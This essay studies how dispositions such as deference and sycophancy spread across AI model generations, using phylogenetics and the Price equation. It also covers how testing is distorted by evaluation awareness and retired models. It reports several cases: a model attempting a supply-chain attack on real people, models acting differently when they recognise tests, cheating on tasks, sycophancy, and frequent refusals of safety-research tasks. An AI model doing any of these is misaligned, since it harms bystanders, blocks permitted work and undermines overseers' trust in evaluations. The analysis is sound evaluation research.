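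Any correction requires a family tree, which companies rarely publish, but researchers can reconstruct one in several ways. *PhyloLM* and *LLM DNA* (2025) group models by their behaviour, and *LLM DNA* generally recovers known sequences such as Llama 2 to Llama 3 without using release dates. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes MoTHer, a method that also works out which model came from which but requires access to the weights.

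Trees built from behaviour are risky for this purpose. If six unrelated models converge on the same answers, the method may place them close together, and the correction will treat their similarity as inherited. A tester should at least leave the disposition under study out of the data used to build the tree. Weights are a better source when available, because neuron order and similar traces do not converge.

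Horizontal transfer is a further problem. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* (Evans, Greenhill and colleagues, 2021) describes simulations in which societies inherited most traits but borrowed some from one another. Standard methods still recovered nearly the right tree when societies borrowed about 15% of their traits every 1,000 years. Borrowing caused larger errors when branches were short, the tree was unbalanced, or a few branches did most of the borrowing. Model families probably have all three features, since they are only a few generations old, a few popular bases have most of the descendants, and many developers learn from the same leading models.

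A tree that correctly describes the descent of weights can still be the wrong tree for deference, if deference mostly passes through distillation. Nunn and colleagues concluded from simulations that researchers should use trees to study a trait only when they are almost certain that it passed from parent to child. Currie and colleagues replied that those simulations had unrealistically high rates of borrowing, and that the tree-based methods did no worse than ordinary regression. Such rates are quite realistic for models, so the more cautious advice seems right.

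When a family tree omits a merge, a disposition inherited from a shared parent can look like convergence. Suppose three separate models back down 10% of the time, and each is merged in equal shares with the same popular model, which backs down 30% of the time. If merging averages these rates, all three children will back down about 20% of the time. If the tree lists only the original model as each child's parent, deference will appear to have risen by 10 percentage points in three independent lineages.

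When models can have several parents, their descent has to be drawn as a network. The blogger manlius describes one attempt, the Model Atlas by Horwitz and colleagues, which maps public models and the steps that connect them. In the atlas, merging is much more common among language models than among vision models. Because the documentation is incomplete, a gap in the map may be a missing record rather than a real break in descent.

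*Evolving view on phylogenetic networks* (2026) explains that biologists have developed statistical methods for estimating such networks, but that these methods are limited by the computation they require and by the difficulty of telling from the data which of several networks is correct. Model developers have an advantage over biologists because they can record which models they merged and which ones supplied their training data.

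With a reliable network, a tester could estimate how much each link contributes to similarity. *Evoked and transmitted culture models* notes that two cultures can be alike because they share a source or because similar surroundings trigger similar behaviour, and mentions regression methods that include shared background, geographical closeness and environment together. For models, the equivalents would be the base model, links through data or distillation, and the kind of users each company serves. Six lineages are far too few to estimate three effects. Hundreds of open models might be enough, provided that models with similar users do not always share the same base model.

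## How can selection be told apart from deliberate steering and biased copying?

In biology, a trend too large and consistent to be chance is usually good evidence of selection. Nettle (2020) explains in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations occur regardless of whether they would be useful, so offspring do not on average differ from their parents in any particular direction. This leaves selection as the only likely cause of a steady trend. In model families, directed change can also cause a steady trend, so a tester who has ruled out chance still has to distinguish directed change from selection.

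### Siblings that are more alike than parent and child

Model family trees on Hugging Face provide an example of directed change. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared the metadata of related models, which lists each model's licence, languages and task, and found that siblings were more alike on average than parent and child. If each fine-tune changed a few entries at random, two siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent, because both would have changed.

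Children match their siblings more often than they match their parent only if most of them made the same change. Suppose an entry has two possible values and a share p of the children change it. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − p and a sibling with probability p² + (1 − p)². The second probability is larger only if p is above one half.

The shift towards permissive licences was also consistent. Parent and child models had different licences in about 15% of 320,065 pairs. A single ranking of the twenty most common licences predicts the direction of 84% of those changes, compared with roughly half if the changes were random. Changes from Google's Gemma licence, for example, were most often to the permissive Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, even though the Gemma licence requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on its terms.

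The study's counts compare each child model with its own parent, so they show that developers tend to loosen licences when they fine-tune. They don't show that models with loose licences leave more descendants, which would be evidence of selection. The study suggests that models are responding to "environmental pressures" such as market demand, but these counts don't establish that selection is the cause. The same family trees could be used to test whether loosely licensed models leave more descendants, because they record how many children each model has.

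Software probably causes some of the resemblance between siblings. Sibling fine-tunes share a tag naming their parent, which the parent itself lacks. About 30% of derivative models also have descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", and a shared template would make siblings look alike. Metadata doesn't record dispositions, but the dispositions of siblings could be compared with each other and with their parent's in the same way. If ten candidates for version three of the deferential family all resemble one another more than they resemble version two, training moved them in the same direction before anyone chose among them.

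### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, published an equation that separates selection from everything else that changes a trait between generations. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, uses, it is

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here z is a parent's trait score, and w is its relative fitness, the number of its descendants divided by the average number. Δz is the difference between the parent's score and the average score of its descendants. The covariance measures selection and is positive if parents with higher scores leave more descendants. The last term, which biologists call transmission, is the average difference in score between descendants and their parents, and in a model family it includes directed change.

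The derivation starts with the next generation's average score. Each parent contributes to that generation in proportion to w, and its descendants score z + Δz, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Because w averages 1 by definition, the first two terms are the covariance of w and z.

Suppose three variants of a model have deference scores of 10, 20 and 30, and leave 0, 1 and 2 descendants. The parents' average score is 20. Weighted by number of descendants, it is (0 × 10 + 1 × 20 + 2 × 30)/3, or 26.7, so selection adds 6.7 points. If retraining then lowers every descendant's score by 5 points, the new average is 21.7. The total change is 1.7 points, about a quarter of what selection contributed.

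Quite different histories can produce the same visible change:

| Descendants of the variants scoring 10, 20 and 30 | Selection | Retraining | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | +6.7 | −5.0 | +1.7 |
| 1, 1 and 1 | 0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| 2, 1 and 0 | −6.7 | +8.4 | +1.7 |

Nettle simulated this problem with songs. In each of 20 generations, 1,000 singers learned from five members of the previous generation, and Nettle tracked how unpredictable their songs were. In one version, singers preferred to learn from those with simple songs. In another, they picked teachers at random but tended to simplify what they heard. In a third, they preferred teachers with complex songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler. The songs' average unpredictability fell along almost identical curves in all three versions, even though selection favoured simplicity in the first, was absent in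 the second and favoured complexity in the third.

Nettle concludes that researchers can't simply apply population genetics tests for selection to culture, because those tests rely on the transmission term being close to zero. The same objection applies to every test in the earlier sections. A high McDonald–Kreitman ratio or an unusually large rise can rule out chance, but identifying selection requires measuring which variants left descendants and what their scores were.

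The equation is an accounting identity that holds for any change, so it cannot predict the next generation, where the covariance may differ. It also doesn't distinguish selection from drift. If each of the three descendants in the example had come from a randomly chosen parent, the covariance would still have been at least +6.7 in 4 of 27 cases, or about 15% of the time.

To remove chance, Gardner recommends defining fitness as the expected number of descendants instead of the actual number. A company could estimate this by showing the same ten candidates to several new groups of test users and recording how often each one wins. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* treats both the number of offspring and their traits as random. This adds a term for cases in which the two vary together, as might happen if a base model's first few fine-tunes were agreeable by luck and their popularity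 attracted more developers to the same base.

Counting descendants also requires knowing which models are the parents. Nettle cites Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that with too many parents there are no parents at all. This may be true of a model that learned from web text containing the output of a hundred older models. If so, neither relative fitness nor the covariance has a clear meaning.

### Dividing up the rise in deference

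Inside a company, the equation becomes simple because one candidate is the parent of the whole next generation. The difference between that candidate's score and the average score of all the candidates is due to selection or luck. Retraining accounts for the difference between the chosen candidate's score and the next generation's average.

Suppose the company behind the deferential family had kept all ten candidates for each release, and someone now tests them for deference.

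| Release | Parent | Average of ten candidates | Chosen candidate | Change from retraining | Change from choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version two | 10% | 12.5% | 14% | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Version three | 14% | 17% | 19% | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| Version four | 19% | 22.5% | 25% | +3.5 | +2.5 |
| Total | | | | +9.0 | +6.0 |

If candidates for the same release have a standard deviation of 3 points, three random choices would have a combined standard deviation of about 5 points. The 6 points from choice are therefore unremarkable, even though the company picked an above-average candidate every time. The 9 points from retraining are much harder to attribute to chance. An average of ten candidates is accurate to about 1 point, so three of them together should be off by less than 2. (The 9 points could still include accidental side effects of recipe changes, which all ten candidates would share.)

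So most of the rise is directed change, and the evidence for selection is weak. Nobody could have learned this from the four released scores alone. Direct measurement would also show whether a trend is flat because the effects of training and launch reviews cancel out.

### Choosing among answers during training

Several studies have measured directed change in dispositions within a single lineage. *Value Drifts* (2025) questioned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at intermediate points in post-training. In one example, a base model took a neutral position on immigration and the finished model took a supportive one. (The "drift" in the title is directed change in the sense used here.)

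Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct increased during supervised fine-tuning and then decreased during direct preference optimisation. They could predict the changes in this second stage fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.74) without training the model, by comparing how the paired answers in the training data affected its internal activity. If the method works for other models, a tester with access to the data could estimate how much training should change a disposition before anyone chooses among candidate models, and then look for selection in any change the estimate doesn't explain.

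Training often works by favouring some answers over others, so the Price equation also applies within a training run, with answers instead of models as the population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) defines an answer's relative fitness as its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A sycophantic answer is equally sycophantic whichever version of the model gives it, so Δz is zero and only the covariance term remains.

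They tested this with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint, an answer that another person had supposedly suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. To measure sycophancy, they compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested a different wrong answer.

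Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Models trained without hints, or with hints that were right 25% of the time or less, hardly responded to wrong hints. The sum of the covariances over 100 training steps came within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint.

Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking because agreement was not part of the reward. That label seems slightly wrong. With four possible answers, a hint that was right half the time was twice as accurate as a random guess, so following it was probably an effective way for such a small model to earn rewards. The trait had its own advantage in training and became a fault only when the hints became unreliable.

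In July 2026, another set of experiments followed such choices over several rounds of training. A researcher first fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The researcher then used new prompts to measure the installed value again, on a scale from 0 to 1.

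Two quantities from each round, multiplied together, predicted how much the kept answers would differ in value from the average candidate. They were the spread (the standard deviation of the value among the six candidates) and the agreement (the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value). If the spread is 0.3 and the agreement is 0.5, the kept answers should score about 0.15 higher than the average candidate. The product needs no further multiplier, probably because the best two of six random draws are on average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. Across 367 rounds, the product accounted for 80% of the variation in the actual differences.

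| Prediction | Average error | Average error if one assumes no change |
|---|---|---|
| Next round's value, from the average of the kept answers | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| Final value, from first-round measurements only | 0.118 | 0.431 |

With added noise, the forecast's 80% ranges contained 89% of the final values, so they were slightly too wide. Two interventions, each tried once, suggest that the quantities are causes and not just predictors. In one, a model's answers had become nearly identical and its value was stuck. Adding answers from the original base model restored the spread, and the value began to move again. In the other, replacing the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer reversed a run that had almost reached the top of the scale.

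Most of the remaining error came from changes in agreement. A judge's preferences can correlate with risk-taking among one set of answers and not among another, and training keeps changing the answers. In one group of runs that differed only by random seed, agreement changed enough that risk-taking rose in some and fell in others. A tester who saw only the final scores would probably attribute the scatter to drift, even though the judge was selecting answers throughout. These were short loops with small models and only two values, so the forecasts may not be as accurate for commercial training.

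This clearly counts as selection when the population is the answers, but when the population is a lineage of models, it is directed change, like OpenAI's thumbs-up reward, and belongs in the transmission term. Both ways of dividing up the change are correct, but a tester has to choose one and use it throughout.

### How a disposition that nobody tests can be selected

A company can select for deference without ever measuring it if deference correlates with something the company does measure. Animal breeders know this effect well. Soubki and colleagues cite the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and chose them only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

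The size of the effect on models follows from a result in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They considered best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The average change in any trait g is

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of possible answers that score no higher than a given one. This is Price's selection term with expected fitness. An answer wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1), and multiplying by N makes the average fitness 1.

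The formula also applies when a company releases whichever of ten candidates scores best on a test. A candidate better than 90% of its possible siblings has a relative fitness of 3.9, compared with 0.02 for an average one. Suppose the test measures instruction-following, its correlation with deference among candidates is 0.5, deference has a standard deviation of 3 points, and both scores are normally distributed. The best of ten candidates scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the test, so deference rises by 0.5 × 1.54 × 3, or 2.3 points per release. If children inherit the whole deviation, deference rises by about 9 points over four releases. With a correlation of 0.2, the total rise would be under 4 points, which drift could easily hide.

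Correlations of this kind are common. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user holds a false belief, collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. A reward model's preference for agreement therefore varies with the prompt, and a lineage could become more or less deferential depending on the mix of questions in the company's tests.

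Selection also requires variation. If a share p of answers has a trait, the covariance between the trait and fitness is p(1 − p) times the trait's average fitness advantage, so it is close to zero when almost all answers, or almost none, have the trait. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review a controlled experiment in which an automatic checker of arithmetic answers sometimes accepted wrong ones. The damage depended on the advantage a trigger gave an answer, multiplied by how often the model already used that trigger. With the word "python" as the trigger, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. A similar error that occurred only half the time did no such harm, because the advantage was too small.

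In true hitchhiking, the linked trait brings no advantage. Soubki and colleagues built a simple case with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where the reward depended only on an answer's quality. Some answers carried a label that was correlated with quality. The label became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

The link can also be a single accident, as with the favourite gemstones. Accidents would raise deference in some lineages and lower it in others, whereas a lasting correlation would shift it in the same direction with each release.

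*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates what happens over many generations when a test only partly tracks what matters. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value. A model's fitness depends on the scores of the beliefs that the test questions activate, and fitter models are more likely to be parents. True value has no effect on reproduction, so it behaves like an unmeasured disposition. A belief counts as deceptive if its score is positive and its value negative.

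In the simplest version, children were exact copies of their parents, and Eicher ran 50 simulations at each setting. When score and value were perfectly correlated, the average true value ended at 0.40 and no deceptive beliefs remained. When they were uncorrelated, true value ended close to zero (−0.03) but varied about twice as much between runs. This is expected because selecting on an unrelated score can change true value only by chance. Deceptive beliefs still rose from an expected 25% to 35%, because beliefs that score well on the test spread, and about half of them have a negative value.

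Stricter selection made little difference to final true value, which stayed between 0.17 and 0.23 across the range of selection strengths. A better test mattered much more, but even at a correlation of 0.8, about 10% of beliefs started out deceptive, and the number that became permanent varied between runs.

Another version drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. The deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, and deceptive beliefs made up 32% at the end. Eicher finds this troubling, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because any belief with a positive score and a negative value counts as deceptive. The neutral cluster is centred near zero on both measures, so many of its beliefs would also count, and the starting share of deceptive beliefs must have been above 10%.

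Eicher then tried several remedies. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.06 when used alone. Making the test gradually more accurate reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also reduced test scores. Combining both with mutation raised true value by 0.12 and reduced deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points without lowering test scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

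The simulations assume that beliefs are separate and have fixed values that simply add up, and that all evaluators share the same standards. None of these assumptions is likely to hold for language models, so the percentages are weak evidence about real lineages. It seems safer to conclude that selection on a test moves an untested trait in proportion to the correlation between them, because this follows from the covariance.

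### Experiments that separate the causes

Picking parents at random helps to check a neutral marker, and it is also the most direct way to isolate selection on a disposition. A company could start several lineages from one model and train them all with the same recipe. It would pick each parent by its usual tests in half of the lineages and at random in the other half. The difference in the disposition between the two groups would measure the effect of selection.

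In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the groups would differ by about 9 points after four generations, and each lineage would drift with a standard deviation of about 6 points. Eight lineages in each group would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The random lineages need only one training run per generation, because picking one of ten candidates at random is the same as training only one. But the other group would need 320 training runs, so the experiment would suit light fine-tunes better than full releases.

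A company that has kept its rejected candidates can get a similar answer with much less work by testing every candidate for deference and checking whether the chosen ones consistently score above their siblings' average. About a dozen choices should be enough to detect selection of the same strength.

Studies of human culture have used other designs. Nettle describes an experiment in which members of the public chose among computer-generated tunes, which allowed selection but no bias in copying. In another, each person in a chain reproduced what the previous person had produced. Selection is impossible in such a chain because everyone has exactly one successor, but the material still changed in consistent directions. Eriksson and Coultas measured both effects and found that people were more likely to choose disgusting stories and tended to make stories more disgusting when they retold them.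 A chain of models, each with one child and no rejected siblings, would similarly show the effect of the training recipe alone.

None of these designs shows whether companies select deference itself or something linked to it. To find out, an experimenter has to change the trait and keep everything else the same. In a 1982 study that Soubki and colleagues describe, Malte Andersson shortened the tails of some male widowbirds and glued the feathers onto others. Males with lengthened tails had more success in mating, so females were responding to the tail and not just to some other quality of long-tailed males. The equivalent would be a launch-test competition, like the one for gemstone answers, between copies of one candidate that differ in deference but not in capability. If the more deferential copies win more often, deference is under direct selection. If they do no better, but deferential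 candidates normally win, deference is probably hitchhiking on a linked trait.

Randomising the rewards during training does not reliably remove directed change. In theory, a reward that carries no information about quality should produce only drift, and Gupta and Joshi report a study in which models learned nothing when half the rewards were reversed. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes striking gains on a maths test after Qwen-Math models trained on random rewards, though other researchers found no consistent gain and sometimes a loss. One proposed explanation for the gains is that the models had memorised test material, and another is that a limit on the size of each training update favours answers the model was already likely to give. If the second is right, the training method can push a trait in a consistent direction even when the rewards are pure noise. An experimenter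 who wants to remove selection should therefore randomise the choice of models and leave the rewards as they are.

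## What records of unmeasured dispositions would the tests need?

Every test described so far needs scores for a disposition that nobody scored when the company chose among its models. Researchers can collect those scores later from stored copies of the models. A model's weights don't change after training, so a stored copy of version two should back down today about as often as it did at launch. Biologists do much the same in the long-running *E. coli* experiment. They freeze part of each population every 500 generations and can thaw old samples to measure traits that nobody was studying when the samples were frozen.

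Measuring a disposition late has an advantage, because a score that did not exist cannot have influenced the company's choice. That advantage ends once someone publishes the results. If an outsider reports that deference has risen from 10% to 25%, the company will probably start checking for it, and what it finds could influence its later choices. A tester should therefore record when each disposition became known and analyse only the choices made before then. It also helps to know what the company noticed before each launch, since people may notice a disposition without testing for it, as some expert testers' doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update suggest.

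A recent investigation is an example of testing after the fact. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran Mythos 5 and other models in simulated copies of the situation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less markedly.

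### Which old models can testers still run?

Testing after the fact requires a working copy of each model, and commercial models become unavailable quickly. Parikh put 31 prompts to 44 models in July 2026 and expanded the census to 96 prompts that September, when three of the 44 models were no longer available. For Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest Claude model in the census, there are answers only to the original 31 prompts. Parikh notes that nobody can measure retired models through commercial services, and calls for a public archive.

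In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and stores the transcript with a report. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, described the commitments as going beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

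So staff at Anthropic should be able to ask an old Claude model a question that nobody has thought of yet. The commitment doesn't give outsiders this access, although Anthropic lists restrictions on research among the downsides of retiring models and is exploring ways to keep some of them publicly available. The commitment also leaves out much of what the tests need. If Anthropic chooses a sibling over a candidate model before launch, the rejected candidate is never released and may see little internal use, so Anthropic has not promised to keep it. The commitment also doesn't mention training data, reward models, or the settings and instructions each model originally ran with.

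Open models are much easier to study. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model, whatever its developer does later. Some developers, including those of OLMo and Tülu, also publish copies from intermediate stages of training, so a tester can measure a disposition at each stage. The PolyPythia seed replicates that Fehlauer and colleagues compared also come with such copies, but they are small pretrained models rather than chat assistants. Testers can use them to estimate how much word predictions vary by chance, but not how much deference varies by chance.

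### Who holds the data?

Old weights are only part of the record. The table lists what each test needs and who has it now.

| Data | Tests that need it | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working copy of each generation | All | Outsiders | Developers, if they keep retired weights |
| Pedigree of weights | All | Outsiders, where developers declare the parents | Developers |
| Links through data and distillation | Convergence, independent contrasts | Developers, in part; nobody for model-written web text | Developers, in part; nobody for model-written web text |
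| Several models per generation | McDonald–Kreitman, HKA, Tajima's D | Outsiders, as sibling fine-tunes | Developers |
| Seed replicates | Comparisons with the rate of drift | Outsiders, for a few small research models | Probably nobody, for full-sized models |
| Neutral probes | Functional-to-neutral ratio, McDonald–Kreitman | Outsiders have candidates, but nobody has shown them to be neutral | Outsiders have candidates, but nobody has shown them to be neutral |
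| Rejected candidates | Price equation, McDonald–Kreitman | Developers, if they keep them | Developers, if they keep them |
| Reuse and deployment | Price equation | Outsiders, for downloads and declared derivatives | Developers |

The frequency increment test needs the fewest records, only dated scores from three or more generations. Because it uses only those scores, it can't distinguish selection from directed change.

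*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* has the best model pedigrees available to outsiders, drawn from Hugging Face metadata. The metadata can identify a model's parent and distinguish fine-tunes from merges, adapters and quantised copies, which store the same weights less precisely. It also includes upload dates, but every model uploaded before 2 March 2022 is dated 2 March 2022. The records track which model's weights another model was built from and sometimes list data sets, but they usually don't link a model to another company's chatbot if it was trained on that chatbot's outputs.

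Downloads are a poor substitute for counts of descendants, because a classifier can run in thousands of products without anyone building on it. The most downloaded model in the study detects explicit images, while the one with the most children is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

Rejected candidates are probably the most useful thing companies could start keeping. Storing a model costs little compared with training it, and companies can't recover a candidate once it is deleted. Even repeating the same training run with a different seed would produce a related but different model.

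### Making scores comparable across generations

A tester has to give every generation the same probes in the same words, including any instructions about the form of the answer. When Parikh dropped the request for a one-word reply, the most popular answers mostly stayed the same, though the favourite painter changed from Picasso to van Gogh. But the models ranked quite differently by how unusual their answers were, with a correlation of 0.58 between the two rankings.

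Sampling settings can matter as much as wording. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, and at zero it should pick the most likely one every time. Parikh requested a temperature of zero from all 105 models, but the setting had no apparent effect on 47 of them, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. Among the models it did affect, WizardLM-2 went from the fifth most unusual to the most conventional. If a provider changed its default temperature between two releases, an outsider could easily mistake the result for a change in disposition.

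Chat products also come with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before each conversation and can revise at any time. A tester who wants to know why users preferred version three should run it with its original prompt, because users react to the whole product. A study of inheritance should leave the prompt out, because a fine-tuned model inherits only the weights. An archive that holds only weights therefore supports only studies of inheritance.

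Refusals raise the question of what to count. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave three Claude models and GPT-5 simulated research tasks with opportunities to sabotage AI safety work. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help. UK AISI later found that the newer Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused much less often.

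Suppose an old model refuses 60 of 100 tasks and sabotages 4 of the remaining 40, while a new one refuses 10 and sabotages 9 of the remaining 90. Sabotage has more than doubled as a share of all tasks, from 4% to 9%, but it is 10% of attempted tasks for both models. The second figure isn't necessarily better, because the old model may have refused the very tasks it would otherwise have sabotaged. A tester should report both figures, along with the number of refusals.

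A change in capability can also look like a change in disposition. Suppose version one answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and backs down on 9 of them, or 15%. Version four answers those 60 and another 35 correctly. It still backs down on 9 of the original 60, but it is less sure of the 35 harder answers and backs down on 14 of them. Its overall rate is 23 out of 95, or 24%, even though its rate on the questions both versions answer correctly is still 15%. A fair comparison uses only questions that every generation answers correctly.

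Probes can also leak into training data. A model trained before the probes became public can't have trained on them, but its descendants may have, so this error grows with each generation. Parikh has published all 96 census prompts and their answers, and future models may well train on both. Researchers can avoid the problem by writing new probes and running them on every stored generation before publishing them. The new probes shouldn't depend on recent events, since older models' training data won't cover those events.

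### Models that recognise tests

Newer models can often tell when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its score no longer reflects its ordinary behaviour, and this error will tend to grow as models get better at recognising tests.

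A model's writing does not reliably show what it recognises. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, while the newer Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. Someone counting these mentions would conclude that recognition had fallen by about half. But when the researchers asked the models directly, the Opus preview was slightly better at distinguishing the sabotage tests from real use.

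In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) reports an experiment showing how models' recognition of a test can distort a comparison between generations. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line in the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Between the two generations, cheating therefore fell by 23 percentage points without the line and by 46 with it. The results come from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

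Recognising tests could even make a trend appear where none exists. Suppose all four versions of the deferential family back down 25% of the time in ordinary use, but only half as often when they recognise a test.

| Version | Recognises the test | Backs down in ordinary use | Backs down in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 25% | 23.8% |
| Two | 30% | 25% | 21.3% |
| Three | 60% | 25% | 17.5% |
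| Four | 90% | 25% | 13.8% |

A tester would see deference fall by 10 points over three releases and might conclude that the company had selected against it. Seed replicates would not expose the mistake, because sibling models would probably recognise the test about equally often. Neutral probes wouldn't either, because recognising a test is unlikely to change which gemstone a model names.

Recognizing a test may not always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's agent safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose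 was correct. A tester therefore needs to know how each generation interprets a probe's purpose, which is harder to find out than whether it recognizes the probe as a test.

This already affects the interpretation of real trends. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Sometimes testers draw no conclusion. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage from the system card, or report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the passage, Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, saw so many mentions of evaluation that it did not expect to learn much about the model's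 alignment without substantial further experiments.

Making tests more realistic only partly stops models from recognising them. Souly and colleagues imitated the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and reran tasks based on UK AISI's own everyday use in this set-up. When the models had to pick out the rerun from a pair of transcripts, the best was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But the models could still pick out the sabotage tests, perhaps because the tasks themselves were suspicious. Deference should be easier to test without arousing suspicion, because people object to chatbots' answers every day.

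Logs of real conversations mostly avoid the problem, and a tester can search them for dispositions that nobody was looking for at the time. Developers hold most of these logs, but some collections are public, such as the million ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. However, users and their questions also change over the years. If version four's users object more forcefully than version one's did, version four may back down more often without being more deferential.

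### Auditing tools and internal measurements

Automated auditing tools are better at discovering dispositions than at comparing them across model generations. Souly and colleagues adapted Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the environment of the model being tested. The auditor adjusts its approach during the test, and if the tested model refuses or mentions testing, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try again. Each model therefore faces a somewhat different test, and the auditor may make more attempts on a model that refuses more often.

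Repeated attempts also mean one test can have several results. Souly and colleagues calculated separately whether a behaviour occurred in the last attempt, whether it occurred in any attempt, and how often it occurred on average. The automatic judge needed checking too. It flagged some transcripts for sabotage, but every one the researchers reviewed by hand was a false alarm.

A tester could use such a tool to find a disposition, then save the messages that revealed it and send the same messages to every generation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. Only fixed tests keep the questions constant, so they are the best of the three for comparing generations, even though models' recognition of the tests can distort the results.

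Even if measuring a trait inside the network avoids test recognition, the scores are hard to compare across generations. Researchers can look for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies deference and measure how strongly it appears. But the pattern depends on the order of the model's neurons, so the same measurement may work on a fine-tune but not on a successor pretrained from scratch. Researchers would have to find the pattern again in the successor, and a score of 0.4 in the old model need not mean the same as 0.4 in the new one. Even next-token probabilities are hard to compare if two models divide text into different tokens, as Fehlauer and colleagues point out. At a minimum, a tester should check in each generation that the internal score still predicts how often the model backs down.

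Anthropic has used internal measurements to compare test recognition across several models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that recognising the test appears to have influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The models share one scale, but their scores depend on the investigator and the judge. cheema also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changed the model's behaviour, which one would need to correct a trend.

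Outsiders usually can't make such measurements. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to detect recognition that the model never puts into words.

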